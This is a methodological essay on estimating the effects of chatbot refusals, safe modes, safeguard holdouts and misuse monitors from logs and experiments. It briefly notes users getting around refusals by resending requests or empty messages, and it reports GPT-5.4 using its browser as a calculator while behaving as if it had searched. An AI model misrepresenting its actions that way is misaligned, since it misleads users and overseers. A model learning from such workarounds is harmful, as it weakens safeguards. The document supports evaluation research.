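| GPT-4o mini (WildChat, general) | 978 | −1.0 (−2.4 to +0.4) | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (WildChat, risky) | 2,994 | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3) | 2% |
| Llama-13b (LMSYS) | 1,226 | +0.3 (−1.2 to +1.8) | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (WildChat, risky) | 2,613 | +8.2 (−5.9 to +22.2) | 24% |

Seven cells show a loss of 3 to 17 points, and six show no clear effect. The interpretation of "no clear effect" depends on the row. For example, only about 2% of GPT-4.1 mini's refused users would have continued after an answer, so a refusal could not have lowered that rate by more than about 2 points. The narrow interval around zero is therefore weak evidence that these users didn't mind being refused.

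The low starting rates also affect comparisons between cells. A refusal lowers GPT-4o's continuation rate by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in the risky sample, and Kireyev concludes that the size of the drop depends partly on who the users are. The gap is smaller in proportional terms, with a refusal removing about 42% of continuations in general traffic and 29% in the risky sample.

For the GPT-4 line, the loss falls from 17.4 points to 13.4 and then 9.8 across three releases. Chance could explain this decline, because the 7.6-point difference between the first and last estimates has a standard error of about 6. Each release also served different users in different months, so the decline doesn't establish that OpenAI learned to refuse more gracefully.

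Adjustment changes some estimates substantially. Koala-13b's raw gap is 21 points, but its main estimate is 3. Embedding matching gives 10.6, so it is unclear how much of the raw gap is bias. In the risky sample, GPT-4o mini users were 2 points more likely to continue after a refusal in the raw data, but about 5 points less likely after adjustment.

### Exact duplicates and near-duplicates

When conversations are exact duplicates, the argument from randomness requires no assumption about users. But most refused conversations have no exact duplicate. In the Vicuna-13b cell, embedding matching found only 61 pairs for 537 refusals, even with a similarity threshold of 0.7. For the March 2023 version of GPT-4, it found 330 pairs for 884 refusals. The main estimator uses all the conversations, so for most of them it relies on the embedding to make different messages comparable.

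Near-duplicates are a weaker basis for comparison than they look. The model may consistently treat the request about cursing at neighbors differently from the one about destroying a house. The embedding would then not capture a difference in the chance of a refusal, and anything related to that difference could bias the estimate.

Kireyev reports what happens in three large cells when the matching becomes stricter:

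| | Main estimate | Pairs with similarity of at least 0.99 | Pairs from different users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | −13.4 | −11.7 (−13.9 to −9.6) | −27.6 (−31.6 to −23.5) |
| GPT-4 Turbo, January 2024 | −9.8 | −3.3 (−7.2 to +0.6) | −10.1 (−17.1 to −3.1) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +8.2 | +4.1 (−0.6 to +8.9) | +1.9 (−3.5 to +7.3) |

In the strictest comparison, the loss for the November 2023 version remains, but the loss for the January 2024 version shrinks by two thirds and its interval includes zero. The estimates from this comparison depend least on the embedding, so they deserve the most weight.

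In these cells, 77% to 84% of the ordinary matched pairs share an IP address, so they are probably one person sending the same thing twice. Kireyev warns that the pairs from different users are less alike (average similarity 0.90 to 0.93), which makes the sizes hard to compare. Still, the jump from 12 points to 28 in the last column suggests that repeat senders behave differently from everyone else.

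Resending a message doesn't by itself unbalance the refused and answered groups. Suppose the model refuses a certain message half the time, 100 persistent users resend it in a new window until they get an answer, and 100 other users send it once. On average, the persistent users produce 100 refusals and 100 answers, and the others produce 50 of each, so persistent users account for two thirds of both groups. But resending changes what the outcome means, because each time a persistent user opens a new window after a refusal, the log records a refusal with no further message, though the user is still there and eventually gets an answer. Some of the measured loss could be people moving to a new window.

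### The trees and the printed formula

Boosted trees split on one axis at a time, which suits embeddings badly because their axes are arbitrary. In Kireyev's worked example, the model refused nine of ten copies of the *Encanto* message. The trees' estimated chance of refusal was 56% for one of the refused copies and 50% for the answered one. If the true chance were 56%, nine or more refusals in ten would occur only about 3% of the time.

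The error matters most for the answered copy. With a refusal chance of 90%, its weight in the effect on the treated would be 9, so this rare answer would represent nine refusals. The fitted 50% gives it a weight of about 1. A good outcome regression could correct for this, but that regression also uses boosted trees, and it predicted different chances of continuing after an answer (29% and 37%) for the same words. We can't judge the trees' overall accuracy from one message, or by comparing the two doubly robust estimates, since both use the trees. Refitting the cells with linear models or a neural network would be an easy way to check.

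It is also unclear which average the study computes. It states that it estimates the effect on the treated, but the formula in its methods section gives the average effect over the whole pool, and an appendix on reproducibility refers back to that formula. The two averages can be quite different, as the earlier example with losses of 2, 5 and 8 points showed.

The worked example is fairly strong evidence that the mistake is in the printed formula and not in the estimates. For the refused *Encanto* conversation, Kireyev calculates a contribution of −0.293/0.1632 = −1.80, where 0.293 is the predicted chance of continuing after an answer and 0.1632 is the share of conversations that the model refused. This is the formula for the effect on the treated; the printed formula would give −0.32. According to Kireyev, averaging contributions calculated as in the worked example over all 36,410 conversations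 in the cell gives the published result of −13.39 points.

### Labels, settings and Gamma

A language model decided what counts as a refusal, and it makes mistakes. Kireyev answers this concern by running the analysis again with labels from WildGuard, an open classifier. Six of the seven losses remain clear, though the three GPT-4 estimates shrink to 13.8, 11.8 and 6.8 points. Vicuna-13b's loss falls from 7.1 points to 1.8, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. In GPT-4o mini's general sample, WildGuard classified 82% of the supposed refusals as answers, so that cell is barely about refusals at all. (The WildGuard intervals treat conversations as independent, which makes them too narrow.)

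Kireyev also asks how many labels would have to be wrong to erase a loss. The concern is a partial answer that the labeller counts as a refusal and that happens to end the conversation. Kireyev estimates from a formula that at least 24% of the labelled refusals in each of the seven cells would have to be such partial answers. When Kireyev changed the labels and refitted everything in two of the cells, the loss disappeared at a lower share than estimated. For the January 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, it disappeared at 17.6% instead of 31.5%. The 17.6% is still 3.9 times the rate at which the two labellers disagreed about refusals in that cell.

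Unrecorded temperature settings are a problem for the LMSYS cells because two users who send the same message at different temperatures may face different chances of a refusal. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times at each of four temperatures, and sorted the responses into refusals, partial answers and full answers. At temperature 0, the category changed between tries for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1, it changed for 13% to 24%. The LMSYS label "Vicuna-13b" also covers versions 1.1 to 1.3, with no record of when the site switched.

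WildChat allows better checks. In its logs, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo refused 8.4% of risky messages in the first month and 25.4% by March 2024, which could mean that users or hidden instructions had changed. Adjusting for the date as well changed the estimates in the three largest cells by at most 0.13 points.

Kireyev addresses the remaining concerns, including the temperature settings, with Γ, the factor by which a hidden trait would have to change the odds of a refusal within matched pairs to explain the result. Three of the six values above 3 come from pairs matched only on the moderation score. GPT-4o mini's value in general traffic is 4.9, but it is for a loss of 13.1 points that the main estimator reduces to 1.0. Koala-13b's value is 3.1, for a loss of 16.0 points that the main estimator puts at 3.1. Kireyev says elsewhere that score matching exaggerates losses when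 messages differ in content, so these values show only that it would take a strong confounder to produce a large bias, and they are little help in judging the main estimates. The other three values deserve more attention because they come from pairs matched on the embedding. They are 6.3 for GPT-4 from March 2023, 3.3 for GPT-4 Turbo from November 2023 and 3.2 for GPT-4o in general traffic.

### When users try again

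Refusals seem to make people stay only in the GPT-3.5 Turbo cell, where the estimate is +8.2 points. Kireyev attributes this to persistent users. He had a language model classify people's next messages after a refusal, and in this cell, 78% of the messages with any text retried the request or tried to break the model's restrictions.

That figure doesn't explain much, because it is also 78% across all 13 cells. But in this cell, 41% of the messages after a refusal contain no text, compared with at most 5.5% in any other cell. An empty message makes the model respond again, and in a spot check the model often then produced what it had just refused.

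The estimate may be positive only because empty messages count as continued use. Kireyev's figures imply that about 32% of refused users continued, and that 24% would have continued after an answer. Without the empty messages, the 32% falls to about 19%, while the 24% hardly changes because only 1.3% of messages after an answer are empty. By this rough calculation, the 8-point gain would become a loss of about 5 points.

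Kireyev argues that the losses in other cells, if anything, understate the loss in satisfied use, since most people who stay after a refusal are still pressing for the same thing. That's plausible, but some people who continue after an answer are unhappy too. We can't tell how many from the classification, because it puts repeated and refined requests in the same category when they follow an answer.

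### Replaying the message

An operator who can still run the model can estimate the propensity score more directly, without an embedding or trees. It can send the logged message to the same version 50 more times, with the same settings and instructions. If 15 of the responses are refusals, the chance of a refusal is about 0.3, with a standard error of 6.5 percentage points.

The analyst can remove the sampling error by counting the logged response as one more draw. Suppose it was a refusal, bringing the total to 16 refusals among 51 responses. Each of the 51 was equally likely to be the one the user saw. Given this set of responses, the chance that the user saw a refusal is therefore exactly 16/51, whatever the model's true probability of refusing is.

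By the same reasoning, a single replay is enough for a valid comparison. The analyst keeps only the conversations where exactly one of the two responses, logged or replayed, is a refusal, because the user was then equally likely to have received either. In the thousand conversations, suppose casual users' messages have a 20% chance of being refused and one-off requesters' messages an 80% chance. The model refused 100 casual users, and 80 of them would get an answer in a replay. It answered 400, and 80 of those would get a refusal. The same calculation for one-off requesters also gives 80 and 80. Casual users now make up half of both the refused and the answered groups, so 45% of refused users and 50% of answered users continue, which is the correct 5-point loss.

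The single replay discards 680 of the 1,000 conversations and gives most weight to messages that the model refuses about half the time. More replays keep more conversations, but messages that get the same verdict every time must still be discarded. Larsen's results suggest that such messages are common. Across all 20 tries per model, the verdict changed for only 18% to 28% of the harmful requests. In one model, the unstable requests were mostly for copyrighted text, and none of the 15 requests about self-harm was unstable by Larsen's measure. Replay would therefore be most informative about borderline requests and almost uninformative about plainly dangerous ones.

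Replay depends on the new responses having the same chance of a refusal as the old one, and this can fail in several ways:

- The model may no longer be available, as with the three dated GPT-4 versions.
- Memory or the system prompt may have changed since. An operator that didn't save them can't reproduce what the model read.
- A deployment at temperature 0 has almost no randomness to use. There is some, because the other requests that a server processes at the same time can slightly alter the arithmetic. In repeated runs without sampling, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that the refusal verdict changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases.
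- Models that write out their reasoning first may settle the matter there. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied prompts for which different reasoning led to different verdicts, while repeated answers from the same reasoning hardly varied. The operator has to rerun the reasoning too, or nearly every propensity score will look like 0 or 1.

With an open model, an analyst can instead read the probability of a typical refusal directly from the model. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) does this for a small Llama model, using the probability that its response starts with "I can't". About 88% of the refusals in its test data fit this measure. But the measure scored only 0.76 at telling refusals from other responses, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so it's a fast but rough substitute.

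No published study appears to have replayed real users' messages and then compared what those users did next. Larsen's data include repeated responses but no users, while Kireyev's include users but only the repeats that happen to be in the log. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini are still available, so someone could do this for part of WildChat before OpenAI shuts them down.

### Votes and ratings

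Other researchers have avoided confounding by choosing a different outcome. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analyzed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two models' responses to their message. Responses that refused for ethical reasons won 8% of the time overall and 4% of the time against normal answers, while normal answers won 36% of the time overall. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current prices, won 16% of the time.

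Kireyev says Pasch's study makes no causal adjustment, which is too harsh. Both responses in a vote answer the same message from the same person, so the user's purpose and patience can't differ between them. Pasch also controls for which two models were competing, and still finds that an ethical refusal lowers the chance of winning by 37 points. A fairer criticism is that the same regression controls for response length. Refusals are short partly because they are refusals, so this control probably removes some of the effect.

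The larger difference is that an Arena vote compares the refusal with an answer shown next to it, while an ordinary user sees only the refusal and has to decide whether to stay. So the 37 points and Kireyev's 3 to 17 points estimate different quantities. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to model how such preferences affect the market and found that strict moderation by proprietary models lets weaker open models compete for risky requests.

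Experiments can assign refusals directly. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, gave 480 participants a harmless or malicious motive for each request and showed them responses ranging from a flat refusal to a full answer. Participants rated flat refusals worst, including on willingness to use the system again. Vague answers that left out anything actionable reduced positive ratings by less than half as much. The motive made little difference.

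Because the researchers chose both the motive and the response, hidden traits did not affect who was refused. But the participants were playing a role, and the responses were written in advance. Someone pretending to want something may not mind a refusal as much as someone who needs it. The participants also only said whether they would come back. Kireyev's log records what people did, but estimates from it depend on all the assumptions above.

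Kireyev also has some evidence on wording. For the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, short refusals led to a 16.6-point drop and long ones to a 9.6-point drop. This agrees with the ratings and with Pasch's finding that longer ethical refusals win more votes. However, the model may give short and long refusals to different kinds of request.

### Continued use is not safety

People can prefer a response that is bad for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 participants rate correct answers, false answers and, in most groups, statements that the system was unable to answer, which were not safety refusals. Participants liked the false answers better than the refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining the refusal helped when refusals were rare but not when they were frequent. Since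 satisfaction didn't follow accuracy, an operator can't expect users to be more satisfied with safer responses.

Kireyev warns operators against optimizing for engagement alone and says they should report the benefits of refusing alongside the lost engagement. But the study measures only the lost engagement. Its outcome is whether the user sends another message, which can't distinguish a person who dropped a dangerous plan from one who found the instructions on another site, or from a novelist who lost patience. The problem is clearest in the GPT-3.5 Turbo group, where some users stayed, sent the request again and got what the model had refused to give them.

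## Choices made by users: combining logs with small experiments

A model's refusals are partly random, and an operator can find out how likely a refusal was by rerunning the model. The operator can't do this when users choose the treatment themselves, for example by turning on an optional safe mode or picking a less restrictive model. The prompt also seldom shows why a user made that choice.

### An optional safe mode

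Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine, and each can choose to turn on a safe mode. The outcome is whether they report the answer as harmful. Half the users are worried and half are relaxed. Worried users report more answers in either mode, and they are much more likely to turn safe mode on. Safe mode lowers the share who report by 4 percentage points in both groups.

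| | Safe mode on | of whom report | Safe mode off | of whom report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried users (500) | 400 | 64 (16%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Relaxed users (500) | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 24 (6%) |
| All (1,000) | 500 | 66 (13.2%) | 500 | 44 (8.8%) |

In the raw comparison, safe mode appears to raise reports by 4.4 points. Adjusting for the text hardly helps. If 60% of worried users and 40% of relaxed users word their questions anxiously, comparing users with the same wording still gives an apparent rise of 4.2 points.

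Real prompts may reveal even less. Many people set a mode once in a menu and keep it for every later conversation. A parent might turn on safe mode because a child shares the account, then ask for help with a tax return. The choice of mode can also affect the prompt, because users who know they are in safe mode may avoid some questions or word them differently. Adjusting for the prompt would then remove part of the mode's effect or add bias.

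*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used both logs and an experiment to study the choice between voice and text. In 398,707 logged conversations, most of the classifiers detected emotional content 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. But in a 28-day trial that randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users among the 981 who completed it showed no clear excess of emotional cues. The researchers conclude that people who want emotional engagement tend to choose voice.

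The trial also differed from ordinary use by giving most participants a daily topic, changing the voice's personality and letting the voice groups use text as well. Fewer than half of the 2,539 recruits finished. Self-selection is still a plausible explanation for much of such a large gap, but adjusting for it would have been difficult because ChatGPT did not record traits such as users' previous experience with AI.

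### Separating outputs from reactions

Jin and Syrgkanis ask separately what each model would output and how users would react to that output. Their causal graph has five variables: the context X (the prompt and any other inputs), the user's hidden state U, the chosen model A, its output M and the outcome Y. The hidden state affects the choice of model and the outcome, but it has no direct effect on the output once the context and model are fixed. The model affects the outcome only through its output.

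They combine three sources of data:

- A large log contains many outcomes, but users chose their own models.
- A small experiment assigns models at random and records the outcomes.
- Replay runs every candidate model on stored contexts, which gives outputs but no outcomes.

Let r(x, m) be the average outcome in the experiment when people who sent context x received output m. The main theorem is that the value of model a for context x is the average of r(x, M) over the outputs M that replay produces for that model and context.

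In the example, suppose safe mode gives a guarded answer 90% of the time and standard mode 10% of the time. If an experiment assigned modes at random, people would report 8.5% of guarded answers and 13.5% of plain ones. The expected report rate is then 0.9 × 8.5% + 0.1 × 13.5% = 9% in safe mode and 0.1 × 8.5% + 0.9 × 13.5% = 13% in standard mode, which gives the correct 4-point drop.

Replay can't give this result with scores from the log. Worried users received 74% of the guarded answers in the log, so the logged report rates are 11.9% for guarded answers and 10.1% for plain ones. With these rates as scores, the same calculation shows safe mode raising reports by 1.4 points.

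### The assumptions and the proof

The theorem has five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models independently of the user's hidden state.
2. Replay produces each output as often as the deployed model would, and only outputs that could also have occurred in the experiment.
3. Users in the same hidden state react to the same output and context in the same way in the log, the experiment and deployment.
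4. Once the context and model are fixed, the hidden state doesn't affect the output.
5. The experiment's contexts have the same distribution as those in the target population.

The proof has four steps. First, the fourth assumption gives P(U | X, A, M) = P(U | X, A) in the experiment, and the first gives P(U | X, A) = P(U | X). So among people who sent the same prompt, those who received a guarded answer and those who received a plain one are the same mix of users. Second, this makes r(x, m) an average over everyone who would send that prompt. By the third assumption, it is also the average reaction the operator would see if everyone were given the same model. Third, replay shows how often the model would produce each output, so averaging r over those outputs gives the model's value for that prompt. Fourth, averaging over prompts gives the model's overall value, and only this step needs the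 fifth assumption.

The proof does not use the log, because the logged users chose their own models, which makes P(U | X, A) differ from P(U | X).

The experiment assigns models at random, so directly comparing its groups gives the values of the models in it. Jin and Syrgkanis therefore overstate the case when they write that identification requires both replay and the experiment. Replay makes the estimates more precise. With 100 people in each mode, the direct comparison in the example has a standard error of 4.4 points. Scoring the two kinds of answer and combining the scores with replay reduces it to 3.5 points, because people in both modes help to score both kinds. By the same reasoning, replay could also evaluate a model that the experiment left out, if the experiment had scored outputs like that model's, although the theorem doesn't cover this case.

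### Six ways to use the log

In the example, r consists of just two numbers. Real outputs differ from one another in countless ways, so an analyst has to predict r from features of the text, and a few hundred experimental outcomes may be too few. The log's outcomes are biased, but they may still show which features matter. Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods:

| Method | Use of the log | Use of the experiment |
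|---|---|---|
| Experiment only | None | Fits r to text features |
| Log only | Fits r to text features | None |
| Representation | Learns a short representation from extra labels, such as user ratings | Fits r to the representation |
| Grounded correction | Fits a first version of r | Learns a correction from the representation |
| Pooling | Helps to fit r | Helps to fit r and sets the log's weight |
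| Pooled correction | Fits a first version of r and helps to fit a correction | Helps to fit the correction and sets the log's weight |

Pooling minimizes (1 − λ) × (error in the experiment) + λ × (error in the log), plus a penalty on large coefficients. The weight λ ranges from 0, which fits only the experiment, to 1, which fits only the log. Pooling selects λ by checking predictions against held-out experimental outcomes.

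Each method recommends the model with the best predicted outcome for each context. The tests measure regret, which is how far the recommended model's true outcome falls below the best available outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every test simulates the users and their choices, so none combines a real log with a real experiment.

The first test used news summaries and an invented formula for the outcome, with 24 combinations of confounding strength and sample size. Pooling performed best at all six strengths of confounding when there were 20,000 logged outcomes and 20 experimental ones. With the same log and 100 experimental outcomes, the experiment-only method performed best at five of the six. The best method's margin was never more than 0.0021.

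The second test used 48 difficult news articles and 20 summarization systems, with one stored summary for each combination of article and system. A language model scored the summaries for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of reader weighted these scores differently. Across 48 settings, pooling had on average 4.8% more regret than the best method in each setting, compared with 7.9% for the log alone, 8.8% for the experiment alone and 77.6% for the representation method, which was the worst.

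The differences between the leading methods may be mostly noise. The experiment-only method never uses the log, yet with 20 experimental outcomes its regret was 0.0170 in the runs with a small log and 0.0140 in those with a large one. That difference of 0.0030 must be due to chance. The best log-based method had lower regret than the experiment-only method by 0.0042 in the small-log runs and 0.0020 in the large-log runs, so the log's apparent benefit is about as large as the chance difference.

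The representation did much better at a different task, estimating each system's average value. Its typical error was 0.020, compared with 0.048 for both pooling and the log alone, and 0.084 for the experiment alone. Errors about individual summaries probably partly cancel in the average. An operator deciding whether to make safe mode the default needs this average more than a separate recommendation for every prompt. A doubly robust correction raised the representation's error to 0.056. With 20 systems assigned at random, each experimental outcome counts 20 times in the correction for its system, which adds a lot of noise.

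### When the log's representation keeps the wrong things

The third test used patches that coding agents had written for real software problems, with 2,000 logged outcomes and 100 experimental ones. Each outcome combined whether the patch fixed the problem with measures of the patch's size, how localized its changes were and how well it kept to the issue. The representation came from statistics about the patches.

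When fixing the problem had zero weight in the outcome, the representation method had 0.0039 less regret than the better of pooling and the log-only method. At a weight of 0.25 their regret was about equal, and at full weight the representation method had 0.0415 more. The patch statistics explained 35% of the variation in the outcome at zero weight but only 8% at full weight.

A representation for a safety study could fail in the same way. If it were trained on user ratings, it might preserve an answer's tone and length but lose whether a recommended dose was correct. It could then be useful for estimating satisfaction but give misleading estimates of harm.

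### Replaying a safety intervention

An operator can partly test the replay assumption by running the current model on its own logged prompts and comparing the results with what users received. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison at OpenAI. The paper mainly uses replay to forecast how often new models will misbehave, by keeping the start of a logged conversation and having the new model write the next response. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

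In 35.2 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7, which was 21 times too low. The team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations and found that the largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay system and the live one. Without those differences, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. An operator studying a rare harm should replay the current model on its own conversations in the same way before relying on replay.

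In longer conversations, the fourth assumption fails because the hidden state influences later outputs. For example, a persistent user's second message affects the model's second response. Memory has the same effect unless the operator saves it as part of the context. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were forecasting misbehavior, which depends less on a user's persistence than continued use does.

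Replay is also harder when the model uses tools. In tests of customer-service agents, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) replaced tools that change records with ones that return synthetic responses, so the tests could not cover lasting changes or side effects. Williams and colleagues had a second language model imitate the tools in coding tasks. When that model had access to the original conversation, the code, past tool responses and read-only network services, its imitations passed for the real run in 49.5% of comparisons (50% would mean they were indistinguishable). Without that access, they passed in 11.6%.

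If replay fails for any of these reasons, the operator can still compare the randomized groups over whole conversations. The estimate will be less precise, but it doesn't depend on the second or fourth assumption.

A safe mode may affect users through more than its answers. If the screen shows a "safe mode" badge, people may trust the same words more. Researchers then have to count the badge as part of the output and collect scores for answers with and without it.

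### Which prompts and people the experiment includes

Safety policies often change only a small share of responses. If safe mode changes one answer in 1,000, an experiment with 10,000 conversations will include about ten where it would make a difference, or about five in each group. The operator can oversample risky prompts and then reweight the results to match ordinary traffic. But if the operator excludes dangerous requests from the experiment, using the fitted r to predict reactions to dangerous answers means extrapolating from harmless ones.

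The fifth assumption matches the experiment's contexts to those of the target population, but the proof also relies on an unstated assumption that people who send the same prompt have the same mix of hidden traits in the experiment and in the target population. Volunteers may be more patient or more trusting than other users who type the same words.

### Planning some randomness in advance

An operator can estimate the effect of an optional mode, while leaving the choice to users, by randomizing who is invited to use it. Suppose a banner recommending safe mode, shown to a random half of users, raises use of the mode from 20% to 50% and lowers reports by 1.2 points. Safe mode then lowers reports by 1.2/0.3 = 4 points among the people whom the banner persuaded to use it. This estimate is valid only if the banner affects reports solely by changing who uses safe mode, and doesn't discourage anyone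 from using the mode.

When the operator controls a safeguard, the simplest design is to withhold it from a small random share of users or conversations, called a holdout. The log should record the probability that each user or conversation is held out, which can differ between low-risk and high-risk prompts. Weighting by these probabilities then removes confounding without needing an embedding.

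Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which assignment probabilities give the most precise estimate of how a planned policy would perform. If the operator knows nothing about the policy or the outcomes, equal probabilities give the best protection against the worst case. If it knows the policy and roughly how common the outcome is under each action, the probability of each action should be proportional to

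(its probability under the planned policy) × √(probability of the outcome after that action).

In a simulated recommender with 10,000 items, 1,000 observations concentrated on the items with the highest predicted success were as informative as 100,000 spread equally across all items. A safeguard that is either on or off leaves much less room to reduce the number of observations this way.

Douglas and colleagues assume that the outcome is something good, such as a user playing a recommended song, so their rule shows people more of what they like. If the outcome is harm, the rule exposes more people to it. Suppose harm follows 1% of conversations with a safeguard and 4% without it, and the planned policy would use the safeguard half the time. The square roots of these rates are 0.1 and 0.2, so the most precise design leaves two thirds of conversations unprotected. An even split increases the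 variance by only about 11%, so the operator would gain little precision from leaving the extra people unprotected.

### The cost of withholding a safeguard

With the same harm rates and a large protected group, a holdout of about 680 unprotected people is enough to measure the 3-point difference with a standard error of 0.75 points. About 20 of them would suffer harm that the safeguard would have prevented. A holdout of 10,000 people would reduce the standard error to 0.2 points, but about 300 of them would suffer preventable harm. The operator should therefore work out how precise the estimate needs to be for the decision before choosing the size of the holdout.

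Whether 20 preventable harms are acceptable depends on what they are. A holdout is easier to justify when the harm is minor and reversible, and when the safeguard itself might cause harm, for instance by blocking an urgent question about an overdose. Phang and colleagues argue that platform users should know about experiments on emotional well-being and take part only if they choose to, especially when the research looks for negative effects. Asking for consent makes the sample less representative, but that is a poor reason not to ask.

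Some experiments don't require removing an existing safeguard. An operator can compare two safeguards it considers equally acceptable. If it can't give a new safeguard to everyone at once, it can introduce it to users in random order and use those still waiting as the comparison group. It could also give a random group a stricter version of the current safeguard, though this measures only the effect of the added strictness. A user's consent can't justify withholding a safeguard when an unprotected answer could endanger people outside the conversation, such as the targets of a planned poisoning.

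## Monitoring and blocking: when the intervention changes what is recorded

Even a randomized holdout can produce a wrong estimate of a monitor's effect, because operators often learn about misuse from the monitor itself. Suppose an operator monitors a random half of 200,000 conversations, and monitoring lowers the misuse rate from 4% to 3%. User reports and occasional staff reviews catch 30% of misuse in the unmonitored half, while the operator catches 90% in the monitored half.

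| | Conversations | Misuse | Recorded misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmonitored | 100,000 | 4,000 (4%) | 1,200 (1.2%) |
| Monitored | 100,000 | 3,000 (3%) | 2,700 (2.7%) |

Monitoring prevents a quarter of the misuse, but recorded misuse more than doubles.

Epidemiologists call this detection bias. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, define it as a systematic difference in how a study determines each group's outcomes, caused by people knowing who received the treatment. One of their examples is a study that found more diabetes among people who started taking statins. These patients may see doctors more often and have more blood tests, so doctors may diagnose more of their diabetes.

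An embedding of the user's text can't fix this. Among conversations with the same embedding, the adjusted comparison gives

(detection rate with monitoring × misuse rate with monitoring) − (detection rate without × misuse rate without).

In the example, this is 0.9 × 3% − 0.3 × 4%, an increase of 1.5 percentage points. The increase remains even if the embedding contains everything about the user, because randomization has already balanced the two groups and there is no confounding left to remove.

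Dividing each recorded rate by its detection rate would give the correct rates of 4% and 3%. Rough estimates of the detection rates can be enough to show whether misuse rose or fell. Recorded misuse rose by a factor of 2.25, so true misuse fell if monitoring raised the detection rate by more than that. To estimate detection rates, the operator has to look for misuse in unflagged conversations.

### Measuring both groups the same way

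Research on policing has dealt with the same problem by using a second source of data. Vollaard and Hamed (2012), in *Why the Police Have an Effect on Violent Crime After All*, compared police statistics with a survey of crime victims in 21 areas of England and Wales. For property crime, both sources gave similar estimates of the effect of having more police. For violent crime, the estimates differed because larger forces reduced crime but also recorded a larger share of it. An earlier version, *The Effect of Police on Recorded Crime vs. The Effect of Police* (2009), attributed the bias to changes in how police recorded violence rather than in how often the public reported it.

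The equivalent for an AI system is a random audit. The operator draws conversations at random from both groups, hides which group each came from, and scores them all by the same procedure, which can be imperfect. If the true misuse rates are 4% in the unmonitored group and 3% in the monitored one, a procedure that catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 1% of everything else flags 4.16% and 3.37% of conversations, respectively. The estimated drop of 0.79 percentage points is about a fifth too small, but it has the right sign. With 10,000 conversations from each group, its standard error is about 0.27 points.

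Rare misuse requires a much larger audit. If misuse were 100 times rarer, then even with a perfect procedure, the audit would need about 1.1 million conversations from each group for the standard error to be a quarter the size of the effect. Oversampling risky conversations and reweighting the results reduce this number, but the score used for sampling must also come from the same procedure in both groups.

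Using the same procedure to detect misuse in both groups doesn't guarantee equal detection rates, because monitoring and blocking may change the text. People who know about the monitor may disguise their requests, and a block can end a conversation before the misuse becomes obvious. For blocking, a safer outcome to audit is one that exists in both groups, such as whether the user's next conversation contains a harmful request.

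A negative control can also reveal detection bias, but Núñez and Matthews point out that it must depend on the same detection process as the outcome. Last week's usage is a poor choice because the log records it automatically for everyone. A better choice is misuse that happened before monitoring began but that reviewers discovered afterwards. If monitoring was assigned at random and reviewers record clearly more of this earlier misuse in monitored accounts, the reason must be better detection.

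### Four interventions under one name

"Monitoring" can refer to several interventions, each of which needs its own comparison:

| Intervention | Groups to compare | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Silent scoring | Conversations with and without a score | No blocks, account actions or notices |
| Blocking above a threshold | Blocked and unblocked conversations with nearly the same score | Scoring, account rules and notices |
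| Later account action | People with similar histories who did and didn't get a warning or ban | Scoring, blocking and notices |
| Users' knowledge | People who were and weren't told about the monitor | Scoring, blocking and account rules |

If users don't know about silent scoring and nobody acts on the scores, it can't change their behavior, so any difference in recorded misuse comes from detection. The operator can therefore score both groups silently and vary only the action that follows. Some systems already separate scoring from action. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic decides whether to allow, monitor or block each cybersecurity prompt.

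The effect of users knowing about an intervention is harder to isolate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with a policy of limiting the model's effectiveness, without telling the user, on requests about developing frontier language models. Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's forecast that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. Willison reports that after protests, Anthropic switched to visibly sending these requests to Opus 4.8. Comparing users before and after the switch would not isolate the effect of knowing, because the answers also came from a different model. An operator that already discloses its monitoring could measure the effect of a reminder by showing one to a random half of users.

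### Just below and just above a threshold

If a filter blocks every message that scores at least 0.8, evidence about the effect of blocking has to come from messages scoring just above and just below 0.8, which should come from similar users. A regression discontinuity design compares these messages by fitting a line to the outcomes on each side, with more weight on messages near the threshold, and measuring the gap between the lines at 0.8.

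An operator may block some messages that score below the threshold because of user reports, and exempt some that score above it. The design is then called fuzzy, and the analyst divides the jump in the outcome by the jump in the chance of a block. Suppose the chance of a block rises from 5% just below the threshold to 85% just above it, and the share of users who send another harmful request in the following week falls from 12% to 8%. Dividing the 4-point drop by 0.8 gives a 5-point drop among users whose message was blocked only because it crossed the threshold.

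This estimate has four assumptions:

- Without the block, the average outcome would change smoothly with the score.
- Users can't control precisely which side of the threshold their message falls on.
- Nothing else that affects the outcome or its measurement changes at the threshold. This fails if staff also review everything above 0.8, because detection would then jump too.
- Crossing the threshold never makes a block less likely.

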